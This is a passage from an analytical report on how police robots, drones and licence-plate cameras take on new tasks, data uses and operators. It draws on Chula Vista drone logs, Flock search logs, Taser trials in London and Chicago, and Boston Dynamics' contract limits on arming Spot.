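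The Reaper and the Heron TP fall between those cases and a true retrofit like the Predator. Their manufacturers designed them to carry weapons, but contracts and politics kept them unarmed in Europe. The difference is practical for a buyer, because engineers had to rebuild the early Predator's wings to arm it, while Germany's Heron TP was unarmed under a clause in its lease.

Retrofits can also prepare the way for purpose-built weapons. The Pentagon memo that cleared the Predator tests in December 2000 also cleared the X-45A, the first American drone designed from the outset to be armed. Air Force officers had fought the State Department's opinion partly because they worried about its effect on that next generation of drones. Similarly, the German government expects to replace the Heron TP in about 2032 with the Eurodrone, which is designed to be able to carry weapons. The budget committee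 decided in May 2022 that the Eurodrone should be armed, so the German debate about starting with an unarmed drone will not recur with that aircraft.

### The robots that never changed

These cases are a poor basis for prediction because in all of them somebody armed the machine or at least set out to. Researchers call this selection bias. Nobody writes a case report about a bomb robot that inspects suspicious suitcases for fifteen years and is then scrapped.

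James reports that the US Defense Department passed 479 bomb robots to law enforcement agencies between 2006 and 2014. Only one killing with such a robot is known, which suggests a rate of about one robot in 500. This estimate is crude, because police departments also buy robots with their own money and the two figures cover different years, but it shows that lethal use has been very rare. A killing is also the only use that no department could keep quiet, so the rate doesn't show how common lesser uses are. Robots that have carried tear gas or flash grenades might be far more numerous, but nobody has counted them.

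The intervals in the European table can also mislead, because only countries that have decided to arm their drones have one. In the four countries with clear dates, that decision came three to eight years after the original limit, which is too selective a sample to show that unarmed drones are typically armed after about five years. Switzerland has no interval, and its true figure might be fifteen years or never. Germany's Heron 1 flew over the wars in Afghanistan and Mali for more than a decade, and nobody armed it. Statisticians handle such cases by counting the years each machine has gone without changing, as they do with patients who are still alive when a medical trial ends. Hardly anyone has recorded those years for police robots.

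Case histories also tend to omit failed attempts. In December 1971, nearly thirty years before Jumper's order, the US Air Force fired a guided missile from a converted target drone, the Firebee. It put none of the armed versions into operation, and its interest in drones faded with the Vietnam War. A critic in 1972 could have predicted that the Air Force would field armed drones within a few years, but it took about three decades.

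A fairer test would list robots when their owners buy them, note the stated use of each, and check all of them again every few years, including those with uneventful histories. Florida and Georgia could begin with their eight schools, since there are few of them and the legislatures are already paying. They would need to write down now what the drones are for, more exactly than "distract", and then record every flight.

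## What usage records show about widening tasks and data

A robot's tasks and the uses of its data can widen without any new equipment, so the evidence for these changes is in routine records. Flight logs list where a drone went and for what kind of call, and search logs list who searched a database and why. Unlike case histories, these records include uneventful days, so a reader can work out what share of the use was unusual.

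The weakness of usage records is that officers write them, often in a single word or code, and agencies decide how much to release. Two sets of American records are large enough to give useful counts: Chula Vista's drone flights and searches of licence-plate cameras sold by Flock Safety.

### How a drone answers an emergency call

The Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center's *Drone as First Responder* describes programmes in which drones wait at fixed points around a city and staff launch them from a command centre when someone calls for help. In Chula Vista, an officer called a teleoperator listens to emergency calls live and can send a drone before a dispatcher has assigned a patrol car. The drone streams video to the phones of officers on their way. The teleoperator can also ring the caller back and decide that nobody needs to come.

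These drones are remotely operated. Chula Vista also has a "drone-in-a-box" that can take off, navigate and land on its own, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*.

The Chula Vista Police Department first flew drones in the summer of 2017, to support tactical operations. In October 2018 it began sending them to emergency calls. Its *Drone Program* page lists crimes in progress, fires, traffic accidents and dangerous people as examples, and notes that department policy forbids using drones for general patrol or surveillance. Because this stated use is fairly precise, the city is a good test case for function creep.

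In *Chula Vista's high-flying first responder reduces costs and response times*, Redmond, a police captain there, gave the original justification for the drones. After deaths involving police around the country, people wanted officers to defuse confrontations, and a drone could show officers what they were about to face. In the department's favourite example, from 2019, witnesses reported a man waving a gun. A drone arrived in about 90 seconds and the teleoperator saw him light a cigarette with the "gun", so officers knew before they approached him that it was a novelty lighter.

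### What Chula Vista's drones were sent to

There are three counts of the flights. The Chula Vista Police Department made one in *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service* (2020). CBS 8, a San Diego television station, obtained another through a records request. The third is in Government Technology's *Drone Cops*, which analysed the city's public data portals.

| Count | Period | Flights or calls | Most common kinds of call |
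|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista police | 2018 to 2020 | About 2,500 | Disturbances, 36.85%; psychological evaluations, 15.76% |
| CBS 8 | January 2022 to February 2024 | 8,883 | Disturbances, 17%; "protected call type", 11% |
| Government Technology | 2018 to 2024 | More than 20,000 | Disturbances involving a person, nearly 12%; mental health evaluations, 6%; domestic violence, 5% |

Critics cite these figures as evidence of creep towards minor calls. Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026) argues that police justified early drones as tools for high-risk situations but often send them to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. The counts partly support this argument. A department spokesman said in 2026 that "we only use them for high-priority calls", which is hard to reconcile with a list that includes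 welfare checks. The department's 2020 paper had called the drones a "paradigm shift for law enforcement response to 'routine' calls".

But disturbances and psychological evaluations already made up more than half of the first 2,500 calls, so the counts don't show a shift from serious calls to trivial ones. If the tasks changed, they did so at or near the launch, when a programme the city had described in terms of crimes and fires turned out to deal largely with people behaving strangely. Call codes are also a poor measure of how serious a call was, because an argument over parking and a man with a knife may both be logged as disturbances.

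Growth alone does not amount to function creep. The department's drones went to about 1,000 calls in 2019 and 4,600 in 2023, when they went to 5 per cent of all its calls for service. Over the same period, the federal government allowed the police to launch from more sites, and by 2021 the drones covered the whole city.

Since then the flights have slowed. The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) reported passing 10,000 missions in March 2022, 20,000 in July 2024 and 25,000 in May 2026. The average fell by roughly a third, from about 360 missions a month in the first interval to about 230 in the second. A sergeant told Government Technology that the department had "trimmed down" the calls it answers because of privacy concerns. Staffing or maintenance could also explain the drop, but the figures are consistent with the agency cutting back voluntarily, which is very rare in the case histories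 of armed drones.

The drone flights at the city's amphitheatre deserve more attention than the call codes. In February 2025 the department received federal approval to fly in airspace it had not been able to use, and began operating drones at the venue for the safety of "large-scale events and concertgoers". The announcement doesn't make clear whether the drones only answer emergency calls from the venue, which would be the same use as before, or watch the audience in case something happens. Watching the audience would be a new task, and would come close to the general surveillance the department's policy forbids.

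The San Diego police have no first-responder programme, but they openly use drones to monitor events. inewsource (2026), a San Diego newsroom, found that the police had used them at the Comic-Con convention, the Pride parade, a marathon and a golf tournament. The police flew 110 operations in the year to June 2025, and the San Diego Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Unit Annual Report FY2026* (2026) lists 135 for the following year. But over the same period, operations outside the city to help its neighbours fell from 15 to 9.

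Police do not always find a use for the equipment they buy. In nearby Oceanside, they spent about $235,000 in grant money on a tethered drone for watching large events, and hoped to share it across the region. They have not used it regularly or lent it to anyone, and the chief told inewsource that he wished they had never bought it.

### More agencies, and plate readers in the air

American aviation rules normally require a pilot to keep a drone in sight, so a first-responder drone programme needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency granted 976 waivers between 2018 and April 2025, when it simplified the process. Techdirt reports that more than 1,000 public safety agencies had received waivers under the new process by February 2026. That figure includes fire and emergency-management agencies. Fewer programmes are actually flying, because a waiver only permits an agency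 to start one.

Some newer programmes begin with much broader purposes than Chula Vista's. Axios' *La Mesa wants to add drones as first responders* (2026) reports that the council of La Mesa, another city near San Diego, approved a one-year project with a $2 million federal grant. The project covers police calls, fires, medical emergencies and major events, so flying a drone over a festival would fall within its stated use.

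Police drones are also gaining the ability to read licence plates. An automated licence-plate reader (LPR) photographs passing cars, turns each plate into text and stores it with the time and place. In 2025 a Flock Safety executive told police customers that the company's drones are "flying LPR cameras as well", according to EFF's *That Drone in the Sky Could Be Tracking Your Car* (2025). Techdirt notes that this takes very little additional software, because the drone already has a good camera.

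Chula Vista's police have promised not to use drone data to bolster plate readers, face recognition or streetlight cameras. But when the city was fighting a lawsuit over its footage, the Los Angeles County Police Chiefs' Association wrote a letter supporting the city, quoted by CBS 8, which said drone data could be integrated with plate readers and "enhanced" by face recognition. The letter shows that other police chiefs regard the combination as a benefit, but not that Chula Vista broke its promise.

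### Searches for immigrants and protesters

Flock's plate readers are mostly fixed cameras on poles, not robots, but they matter here because the company's drones can now collect the same kind of data, and because the search logs show in detail what happens to that data after collection.

Police who search Flock's camera network must enter a reason. Researchers obtain the search logs through public-records requests and count the reasons that contain words such as "ICE", for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, or "protest". In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* used this method on a log from Danville, Illinois, which contained more than 4,000 searches that state and local police around the country had run for federal authorities or with a possible immigration focus. ICE had no contract with Flock, which mainly marketed the cameras to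 small towns for dealing with carjackings and finding missing people.

Officers had mentioned ICE under both the Biden and Trump administrations, but every search that gave "immigration" as its reason came after President Trump took office in January 2025. A change in national policy gave old data a new purpose without any change to the cameras.

Analyses elsewhere found the same pattern. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE accessing Flock automated license plate reader cameras via local law enforcement* recounts that in Virginia, journalists counted nearly 3,000 immigration-related searches over 12 months in logs from one town and one county, even though police in the state had said they would not use their systems this way. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* found that agencies as unexpected as Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation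 Commission ran immigration searches in January 2026.

EFF analysed more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025, and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38 of these, and 19 agencies ran searches connected with the "No Kings" marches against the Trump administration. In most cases the officers named no crime, but some did have a crime in mind, and a few were investigating threats against the protesters.

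Hundreds of searches out of 12 million is fewer than one in 10,000, so monitoring protests, at least under that name, was a very small part of what police did with the system. These searches could still do harm, since a single one can cover everyone who drove to a march.

The best data on what share of searches concern immigration come from the school district in Alvin, Texas, south of Houston, which has eight Flock cameras. The 74's *ICE Taps into School Security Cameras to Aid Trump's Immigration Crackdown* (2026) reports that in one month from December 2025, more than 3,100 police agencies ran over 733,000 searches that included those cameras, or nearly a thousand an hour. Of these, 620 gave an immigration-related reason, about one in 1,200. Thirty agencies ran those 620 searches, but one deputy in Grant County, Indiana, ran 238 of them, well over a third, for a single investigation, so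 the total makes the practice look more widespread than it was.

For the school district this is a data change, because records from cameras meant to protect pupils helped federal agents look for immigrants. It is also an operator change, because the settings appear to let officers from other states search the district's cameras for immigration purposes but stop Alvin's own school police from doing so.

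### How a checkbox changes the operator

To lend a robot, its owner has to agree, hand it over and do without it for a while, and the loan usually leaves paperwork. Sharing a camera's data through a database involves none of this. The owner keeps the camera while the borrower uses its data, and neither has to speak to the other.

Each Flock customer controls its own cameras and can keep the data private, share it with chosen agencies, or open it to all agencies within a certain distance, in the same state, or across the country. Ticking one box in the settings turns on national sharing, and after that the owner doesn't approve individual searches. A national search automatically checks every camera in the shared pool, so the officer running it doesn't choose which cameras to include. A police lieutenant in Mesquite, Texas, told The 74 that there was "no efficient mechanism" for leaving schools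 out.

A Texas officer looking for a woman entered "had an abortion, search for female" as the reason for a search that reached 83,345 cameras on 6,809 networks, according to EFF. Some of those cameras were in Washington, a state that protects access to abortion.

The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) describes three ways immigration agencies gained access to police networks, which it calls the front, back and side doors. Its researchers asked 48 police agencies in Washington state for their logs and sharing settings, and reviewed records from 35. At least eight agencies had shared their networks directly with the US Border Patrol (the "front door"). Border Patrol searches also appeared in the logs of at least ten others that had never explicitly authorised its access (the "back door"). Local officers also used their own accounts to run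 searches as a favour to federal colleagues (the "side door").

Indirect federal access through local police is the hardest of these to prevent. Flock says that ICE cannot directly access its cameras, that it has paused its federal pilot programmes, and that it now labels federal users separately so that customers can exclude them. These measures don't stop a local officer from searching for a plate that a federal agent reads out over the phone. A lieutenant in Carrollton, Georgia, said that if federal agents asked for help with an immigration case, "we will assist them — no questions asked."

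Owners can also lose track of who has access. A settings report for the police in Renton, Washington, listed 91 organisations that shared data with them, but their log recorded searches across as many as 6,511 networks. The Center concluded that outside researchers could not determine how far any agency's data travelled, and that the people running the systems might not know either. For three years from 2017, police in Chula Vista supplied data from their plate readers to immigration agencies without realising it.

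### What the logs leave out

The reason field is the weakest part of a search log. About 20 per cent of the searches EFF reviewed gave only a vague reason, such as "investigation" or "suspect", and any of these could have been about a protest or an officer's spouse. Flock has since made officers choose from a standard list, which makes the entries more uniform but not more reliable. The Grant County deputy's 238 searches were labelled "Immigration (civil/administrative) – Test".

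Keyword counts also include some searches that had nothing to do with immigration. Police in Little Elm, Texas, told The 74 that a detective had chosen "immigration" while helping federal agents with a sex-crimes case and a terrorism case, and Texas City blamed a clerical error for its entries. The counts miss other searches that did concern immigration, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Totals from different towns cannot simply be added together, because one national search appears in the log of every network it touches. The Danville, Virginia and Texas counts may therefore partly overlap where their dates do. The logs also record what an officer searched for but not the results, so they cannot show how many searches led to an arrest.

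Some searches run automatically, comparing the plate of every passing car with a "hotlist" of wanted plates. Maass (2026), in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, found that police in Sparks, Nevada, used a federal hotlist of immigration violators while their public web page listed immigration enforcement as a prohibited use. Someone who counted only the searches officers typed could miss these automatic checks.

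Agencies also withhold much of this information. El Cajon, California, released records of more than 16 million searches in February 2026 with every reason and plate blacked out, according to *Data update* (2026) by Have I Been Flocked, an activist site that collects the logs. The remaining fields can show how heavily the system is used but almost nothing about what it is used for. The town of Sedro-Woolley, Washington, told the Center for Human Rights that it had no logs to release because it had never run the report that produces them. Official auditors have an easier task because they can demand the missing fields.

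Drone records have similar gaps. In the Chula Vista records that CBS 8 received, 11 per cent of flights, almost a thousand, were listed under "protected call type" with no stated purpose. The department would not explain the label, citing pending litigation. Arturo Castañares, a local newspaper publisher, sued for the video, and after about four years the city had to hand over footage and pay his legal fees. The video matters because a flight log can show that a drone crossed a neighbourhood but not whether its camera lingered over a garden.

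CBS 8 and the police department give very different arrest figures. CBS 8 found that 21 of the 8,883 flights had ended in an arrest or citation. The department claims that drones have "played a role" in 4,138 arrests since 2018, or about one for every six missions. Most likely, the station counted flights whose recorded outcome was an arrest, while the police counted every arrest where a drone had helped. Both figures may be accurate, but neither measures how many of those people would have escaped without the drone.

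### Streetlights, border drones and delivery robots

San Diego's streetlight cameras are a clearer case of data change than Flock's, because nobody had sold them as a police tool. In 2016 the city approved a plan costing about $30 million for energy-saving streetlights, more than 3,000 of them with sensors. The stated uses were saving power, measuring traffic and helping drivers find parking. The sensors included cameras, and in August 2018 detectives began using the video, at first in a murder case. Within about a year they had used it in more than 140 investigations. In 2020 they also searched it for evidence from protests, and that September the mayor had the cameras switched off until the city could write rules for them. Three years later the council approved about 500 new streetlight cameras with plate readers, this time explicitly for police use.

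US Customs and Border Protection bought unarmed Predator drones to watch the country's borders. Flight logs released after a lawsuit listed nearly 700 flights for other agencies between 2010 and 2012, including the FBI and local police. In 2011 one of the drones helped a North Dakota sheriff arrest members of a family after a dispute over six stray cows, and in May 2020 another flew over the protests in Minneapolis. The border agency's own crews still controlled the drones remotely, so these were mainly changes of task. But they had much the same effect as a change of operator, because someone outside the agency was choosing what to look at.

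Autonomous robotaxis and delivery robots film the street to navigate. EFF's *Drones and Robots* warns that machines like these produce large new streams of data that police will want. By mid-2023, reporters had already found about ten search warrants for robotaxi video in San Francisco and Arizona. In Los Angeles, Serve Robotics gave the police footage from a food-delivery robot that two men had tried to steal.

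Both are data changes, but the warrants are more serious. A company that reports the theft of its own robot is doing what any shop with a security camera would do. A warrant for whatever a passing taxi happened to film lets police use footage from a navigation system as evidence, although a judge has at least had to approve the request. Ten warrants is far fewer than the number of entries in the Flock logs, but the count covers only what reporters could find in court files, so it leaves out any requests that companies granted without a warrant.

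### The case for wider use

Police can reply that a new use is often lawful, useful and approved. Many states do not forbid local police from helping with immigration enforcement, and *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 departments do so. In 2020, Carrollton's officers used the same national search to rescue a one-year-old kidnapped at gunpoint. Chula Vista's council reviews the police drones every year under a state law, and in April 2026 it voted unanimously to approve the department's report.

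The main evidence that drones are useful is their speed. Chula Vista's police give an average response time of 97 seconds, but that covers only the missions on which the drone arrived before the patrol car. Government Technology gives a fairer comparison. In 2024, drones reached the most urgent calls in about 3.5 minutes on average, while patrol cars took nearly 8. In Oceanside, a trial programme halved response times for top-priority calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026).

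The strongest evidence comes from Montgomery County, Maryland, where Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former police officer, ran the first randomised trial of such a programme between December 2025 and April 2026. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* reports that in 652 deployments, drones arrived a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. In 19.5 per cent of deployments, the pilot decided that no officer was needed. Response times improved even on calls without a drone, presumably because officers had more time for them.

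These results make a good case for sending drones to urgent calls. They are weaker support for anything beyond that, since a camera drone cannot stop a burglary or treat a wound, and Mourtgos has yet to report whether drones reduce the use of force or are worth their cost. Response times are also irrelevant to how the video is used afterwards, so a city could accept all the Maryland figures and still refuse to let its drones read license plates.

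The argument that a search is acceptable because it is lawful and approved is incomplete when data crosses state lines. A search that an officer in Georgia runs for ICE may be lawful there and still use cameras in a Washington town, where state law bars police from helping with civil immigration enforcement. The town's council approved the cameras but never considered that search.

San Francisco's police have tried a more open way to widen a drone's tasks. *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026) is a registered study in which pilots would deliberately send drones to lower-priority calls in one district between May and August 2026, with a coin flip deciding which eligible calls got one. Critics accuse Chula Vista of making the same change quietly, but San Francisco's police announced it beforehand, limited it to a list of call types and planned a comparison with ordinary patrols. The trial was to measure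 how long callers waited, how each call ended and whether officers were safer, but none of these measures covered what the drones filmed along the way.

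## What experiments show about new weapons and the use of force

Warnings about armed police robots depend on the claim that officers who get a new weapon will use force they would not otherwise have used. Supporters of less-lethal weapons claim that the new weapon instead replaces something worse, usually a gun. Researchers have tested both claims on the Taser, a hand-held device that fires two darts on wires and disables a person with an electric current.

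*The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) uses a simple model to explain how both claims can be true. An officer who wants to arrest someone can talk, use hands or use a gun, and weighs how long each would take, who might get hurt and whether it could lead to discipline. A Taser falls between hands and a gun. Some officers will use it instead of shooting, and others will use it instead of wrestling, because it keeps them out of reach. But it can also be quicker than talking, and if officers use it for that reason, which critics call "lazy cop syndrome", total use of force goes up.

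### How Tasers spread in Britain

Most British police officers don't carry guns, and ministers introduced the Taser for the few who do. After a trial in five forces, Home Office minister Flint (2004) told Parliament that chief officers throughout England and Wales could issue Tasers to firearms officers for use where commanders had already authorised guns.

In 2007 the Home Office widened the policy on Tasers twice. It first allowed them wherever the officer in charge had reason to expect violence serious enough to require force, according to the Police Foundation (2017). Then, on 1 September, ten forces began a one-year trial of Taser use by specially trained officers who were not firearms officers, according to Hansard (2008), the record of Parliament. DOMILL, the government's medical advisers on less-lethal weapons, called the trial "an extension of the then extant policy" in its *Statement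 on a review of the first year of operational use* (2008).

That description understates the change. A firearms officer may use a Taser instead of a gun, but an officer without a gun mostly uses it instead of hands, a baton, spray or talking, though it may sometimes avoid the need to call armed colleagues. Ministers announced each step, which makes this a weak example of function creep in Koops's sense, but the original justification no longer fitted most of the officers carrying Tasers.

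| Period | Recorded Taser uses | Share in which police discharged it |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 (UK) | 624 | About half |
| 2016 (England and Wales) | 11,294 | 17% |
| Year to March 2019 (England and Wales) | 23,500 | 15% |
| Year to March 2025 (England and Wales) | 33,421 | 8% |

The 2007 figures come from the Police Foundation. The others come from the Home Office's *Police use of TASER ® X26 conducted energy devices statistics* (2017), Jacques's *Police use of Taser up by a third* (2019), and the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025). A "use" includes drawing the Taser or putting its red aiming dot on someone. The Home Office changed its recording method in 2017, so the first two rows are not strictly comparable with the last two.

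Even so, most of the growth in Taser use was in threats. Police discharged Tasers 1,910 times in 2016 and 2,557 times in the year to March 2025, a much smaller rise than in total uses. Tasers also have not become mainly a tool for trivial incidents. In 65 per cent of the 2025 reports involving less-lethal weapons, officers recorded that the person had a weapon, though this relies on the officers' own accounts.

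The Home Office attributes the doubling in recorded Taser use between 2018 and 2021 to more trained officers, more devices and better recording. The total has been stable since then. These figures don't show whether the typical carrier became readier to use a Taser, because the department doesn't know how many officers carry one, as a minister admitted in a written parliamentary answer, *Police* (Jones, 2025). They also don't show what officers would have done without the Taser, which would require a comparison group.

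### The London trial

The City of London Police, which covers the capital's financial district, was the first force in England and Wales to test Tasers with ordinary frontline officers. *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of the trial, in which researchers randomly chose which shifts would have Tasers. According to the University of Cambridge, 400 shifts between June 2016 and June 2017 included an officer with a Taser and 400 did not, and police dealt with 5,981 incidents in all. The lead researcher's lecture slides, *What Police Wear and Why It Matters* (Ariel, 2019), instead describe 678 shifts over six months, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

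Officers carrying Tasers used force 48 per cent more often than officers on Taser-free shifts. Their colleagues without Tasers on the same shifts used force 19 per cent more often. Across the whole police force, the rate was 23 per cent higher. Officers drew a Taser only nine times and shocked someone only twice, so nearly all the extra force was of other kinds, which could be anything from handcuffing to spraying an irritant and would not appear in a count of Taser firings.

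Ariel and colleagues attribute this to the "weapons effect", in which seeing a weapon makes people more aggressive. The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz first reported it in 1967, after a laboratory experiment in which people gave electric shocks with a rifle in view. In Ariel and colleagues' account, a suspect who sees the Taser feels threatened and becomes hostile, and the officer responds with more force. They suggest hiding Tasers, but the trial did not test that.

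The trial's results have other possible explanations. Officers with a Taser may be bolder. Ariel thinks the police probably did not start the trouble, because complaints and injuries to suspects did not rise, but there were only five complaints on Taser shifts and nine on the others, too few to reveal much. Controllers might also send Taser officers to the most dangerous calls. That could account for part of the 48 per cent, but it would not explain why their colleagues, left with the easier calls, also used more force.

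The 23 per cent figure is the most trustworthy because it compares whole shifts, and the researchers randomly assigned shifts, not officers. The comparison may still be flawed, because the 58 officers qualified to carry Tasers mostly worked on the Taser shifts, according to Ariel's slides. If those officers were already more inclined to use force, the Taser shifts differed from the others in their officers as well as their equipment.

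The evidence that carrying Tasers increases assaults on officers is much weaker than the headlines suggested. Officers suffered six assaults on Taser shifts and three on the others, which the researchers regard as a significant doubling. But if nine assaults were spread at random over two equal sets of shifts, the split would be at least this uneven about half the time.

The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected that the police force in the trial was small and unusual and that other forces handle several thousand incidents a day, according to PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*. That is a good reason to repeat the trial in a city with more street violence, but not to dismiss the rise in the use of force, which is based on many more events than the assault figures are.

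### The Chicago study

Ba and Grogger's study of Chicago's police used far more data, 36,112 use-of-force reports from 2005 to 2015, but had no random assignment. Until March 2010, mostly sergeants and training officers had Tasers. That month the department began issuing about 400 to patrol officers, aiming to put one in every car.

The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in use of force among sergeants, who had Tasers all along, from the change among patrol officers. If a citywide rise in crime affected both groups equally, the subtraction would remove its effect. The method is valid only if the two groups' use of force would have followed parallel trends without the new Tasers. Statistical tests detected no difference between their trends before 2010.

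| Reported uses of force per 100 officers a month | January 2005 to February 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |

In the first two and a half years, force by patrol officers rose by 0.53 and force by sergeants by 0.25. The difference of 0.28 is just over 10 per cent of the patrol officers' starting rate. The evidence for this difference is marginal because it meets only the loosest of the usual standards for statistical significance. Patrol officers used Tasers much more often than before and other kinds of force only slightly less, so Tasers mostly added to the use of force in this period.

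After September 2012 the study finds the reverse, a fall in total force of about 14 per cent, with Tasers replacing both milder and more severe methods. But patrol officers were using force about as often as before 2010. The estimate is negative because sergeants' use of force had risen, and the method assumes that patrol officers' use would otherwise have risen too. If the increase had a cause specific to sergeants, the 14 per cent reduction may not be real.

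Ba and Grogger suspect that training explains the difference between the two periods. In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and made officers requalify, with new material on the weapon's health risks and officers' legal liability. But everyone had to requalify, including the sergeants, so the study can't isolate the effect of training. *The Impact of Training on Use of Force by Police* (Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that training can reduce the use of force. It describes a trial in one English police force, where 1,843 officers took a new safety course in different weeks of the year. The course reduced the use of force without making officers more likely to be harmed, according to King's College London's *Police use of force study finds significant reductions through new training*.

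The Chicago study found no significant change in police shootings, the outcome that supporters of Tasers care about most. But gun use is rare, with firearms involved in only 733 of the reports, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a halving. Officers with Tasers did use guns less often in a training exercise that Ba and Grogger summarise. Sousa and colleagues (2010) put 64 officers through staged encounters, giving half of them a Taser as well as their usual weapons. When the resistance was potentially lethal, 7 of the 32 officers with Tasers used their guns, compared with 17 of the 32 without. So officers can substitute a Taser for a gun when they have both and a scenario clearly calls for one of them, but the exercise doesn't show how often that happens on the street.

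Tasers reduced injuries to police officers in Chicago but did not measurably change the civilian injury rate. Patrol officers had been hurt in 32 per cent of incidents, and the Tasers reduced that share by about 6 percentage points at first and 4 or 5 later. In the department's reports, suspects were injured in 37 per cent of Taser incidents, compared with 41 per cent of those involving punches, kicks or batons and 22 per cent of those involving milder methods such as pepper spray. This may explain the civilian result, because a Taser makes a suspect safer only if it replaces a harsher method.

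### From a belt to a drone

The London and Chicago studies were both about weapons that officers carried, so applying their findings to a Taser on a drone, such as the one Axon once planned for schools, requires some extrapolation.

The effect of availability probably carries over to drones, and may be stronger. Patrol officers in Chicago went from almost never using a Taser to using one about once every 180 officer-months because it was in the car. A first-responder drone goes to many more scenes than a specialist team, and usually gets there first. In Chula Vista, many of those calls were about disturbances or mental health. If the drones there had carried Tasers, the alternative to using them at most calls would probably have been waiting or talking rather than gunfire.

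The case for replacement is much stronger at a siege, where armed officers already surround someone and may be about to shoot. A city that wanted only this benefit could copy the rule Britain adopted in 2004 and kept for three years, which allowed the weapon only where a commander had authorised guns.

The weapons effect would apply less directly to drones. A hovering drone with a weapon is hard to hide, and once people know that some police drones are armed, they may assume that all are, so they could become hostile even to drones that are only taking pictures. But a suspect who attacks a drone damages a machine instead of hurting an officer. The researchers in the London trial attributed the extra force partly to officers responding to aggression in person, which a pilot miles away has no need to do.

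Distance also removes a common justification for force. Officers in England and Wales gave protecting themselves from violence as a reason in 61 per cent of use-of-force reports in the year to March 2025. A pilot could not honestly give that reason, so a strict policy could rule out many shocks. Pilots could still cite danger to colleagues or bystanders, or the need to make an arrest, which officers gave as a reason in 54 per cent of reports.

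A practical weakness of the Taser drone is that it can't handcuff the person it shocks. A standard shock lasts five seconds, to give officers on the spot time to take hold of the person. If no officers have arrived, the pilot must either let the person get up or fire again. Even with officers present, 22 per cent of discharges in England and Wales involved more than one firing, and 10 per cent included a shock longer than the standard five seconds. The drone must also come within 30 feet, the maximum reach of its wires, and its pilot must judge through a camera whether the person is standing at the top of a staircase or holding a child.

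Isaacs and colleagues found plausible arguments both for and against the idea that distance makes people readier to use force. Studies of belt-worn Tasers can't test this idea because the officer was always close to the suspect, and the Montgomery County trial can't because its drones carried cameras, not weapons. Sousa's exercise suggests a safe way to test it. Researchers could put officers through the same staged encounters, randomly assigning some to act in person and others through a robot, and compare how soon each group threatened or used force. They would have to count threats as well as shocks, because more than 90% of Taser uses in England and Wales end without a discharge.

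Public support for Tasers is also a poor guide to support for armed robots. Ariel's slides report a national survey of 2,000 people that found majorities between 57 and 88 per cent on six questions. These covered trust in local officers and support for issuing Tasers more widely, but also whether complaints would rise and whether people would be less willing to approach the police. The public therefore seems to have supported Tasers while expecting them to cause some harm. None of the questions mentioned robots, and the prospect of armed robots set off the backlash in San Francisco.

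## How vendor licences and sales contracts limit use

A robot's maker can limit how the robot is used by writing conditions into the sale, lease or licence contract, without waiting for a council or court to act. These contracts are private agreements, so usually only the vendor can enforce the conditions, and the vendor can also drop them.

### From the clause to the penalty

Boston Dynamics put its robot dog Spot on open sale in June 2020 for just under $75,000 and required buyers to agree not to arm it, according to CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale*. The company also turned some customers away, and a vice president told the Associated Press that one had wanted Spot for a haunted house, according to FAD Magazine's *You can now buy Boston Dynamics's four legged Spot robot* (2020).

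Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020, last revised December 2025) prohibits customers from using the robot "to harm or intimidate any person or animal", as a weapon, or to enable a weapon. The ban on enabling a weapon covers a Spot that carries no gun but finds targets for someone who does. A customer accepts the terms by placing an order or paying.

American police must also publish a use policy before the first delivery, which "should address" privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponisation. They must take a basic training course and discuss with the company how they plan to talk to the public. The company leaves the content of the policy to the police, so these duties do little to stop a department from using the robot for more and more trivial jobs.

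The company can't act on a breach until it finds out about it, and the sale terms give it no right to inspect a robot it has sold. It may use the robot's recorded data for repairs and product improvement, but not to police its customers. It would probably learn of an armed Spot from a news report, a video or a technician who opened the robot for repair.

Arming the robot voids the warranty and automatically ends the software licence, and the company "may disable some or all Product functionality". The customer has to cover claims by anyone the robot injures. The company can also sue the customer. The contract normally bars either side from claiming indirect damages from the other, but it makes an exception when a customer breaks the weapons ban. Even so, the company would have to prove a loss, and the damage one armed robot does to a brand is hard to value.

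Resale weakens these limits because the buyer owns the hardware from delivery and can generally sell it to someone who has signed no agreement. Boston Dynamics' main control over that next owner is the software licence, which is not transferable, so someone who buys a used Spot has no right to run the software that makes it walk.

A lease gives the vendor much more power. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), the company remains the owner, may inspect the robot on ten days' notice and forbids subletting without its consent. If a customer breaks the terms, the company can take the robot back "wherever found". It can also act on credible information that a customer intends to break them. The ban on subletting is probably the most useful clause in either contract for a city worried about operator change, because it bars a department from quietly lending the robot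 to a neighbouring force.

### The paintball gun

The best-known test of the Spot conditions was an art project. In February 2021 MSCHF, a Brooklyn art collective, mounted a paintball gun on a Spot it had bought and let strangers on the internet take turns using their phones to steer the robot and fire the gun inside a mock gallery.

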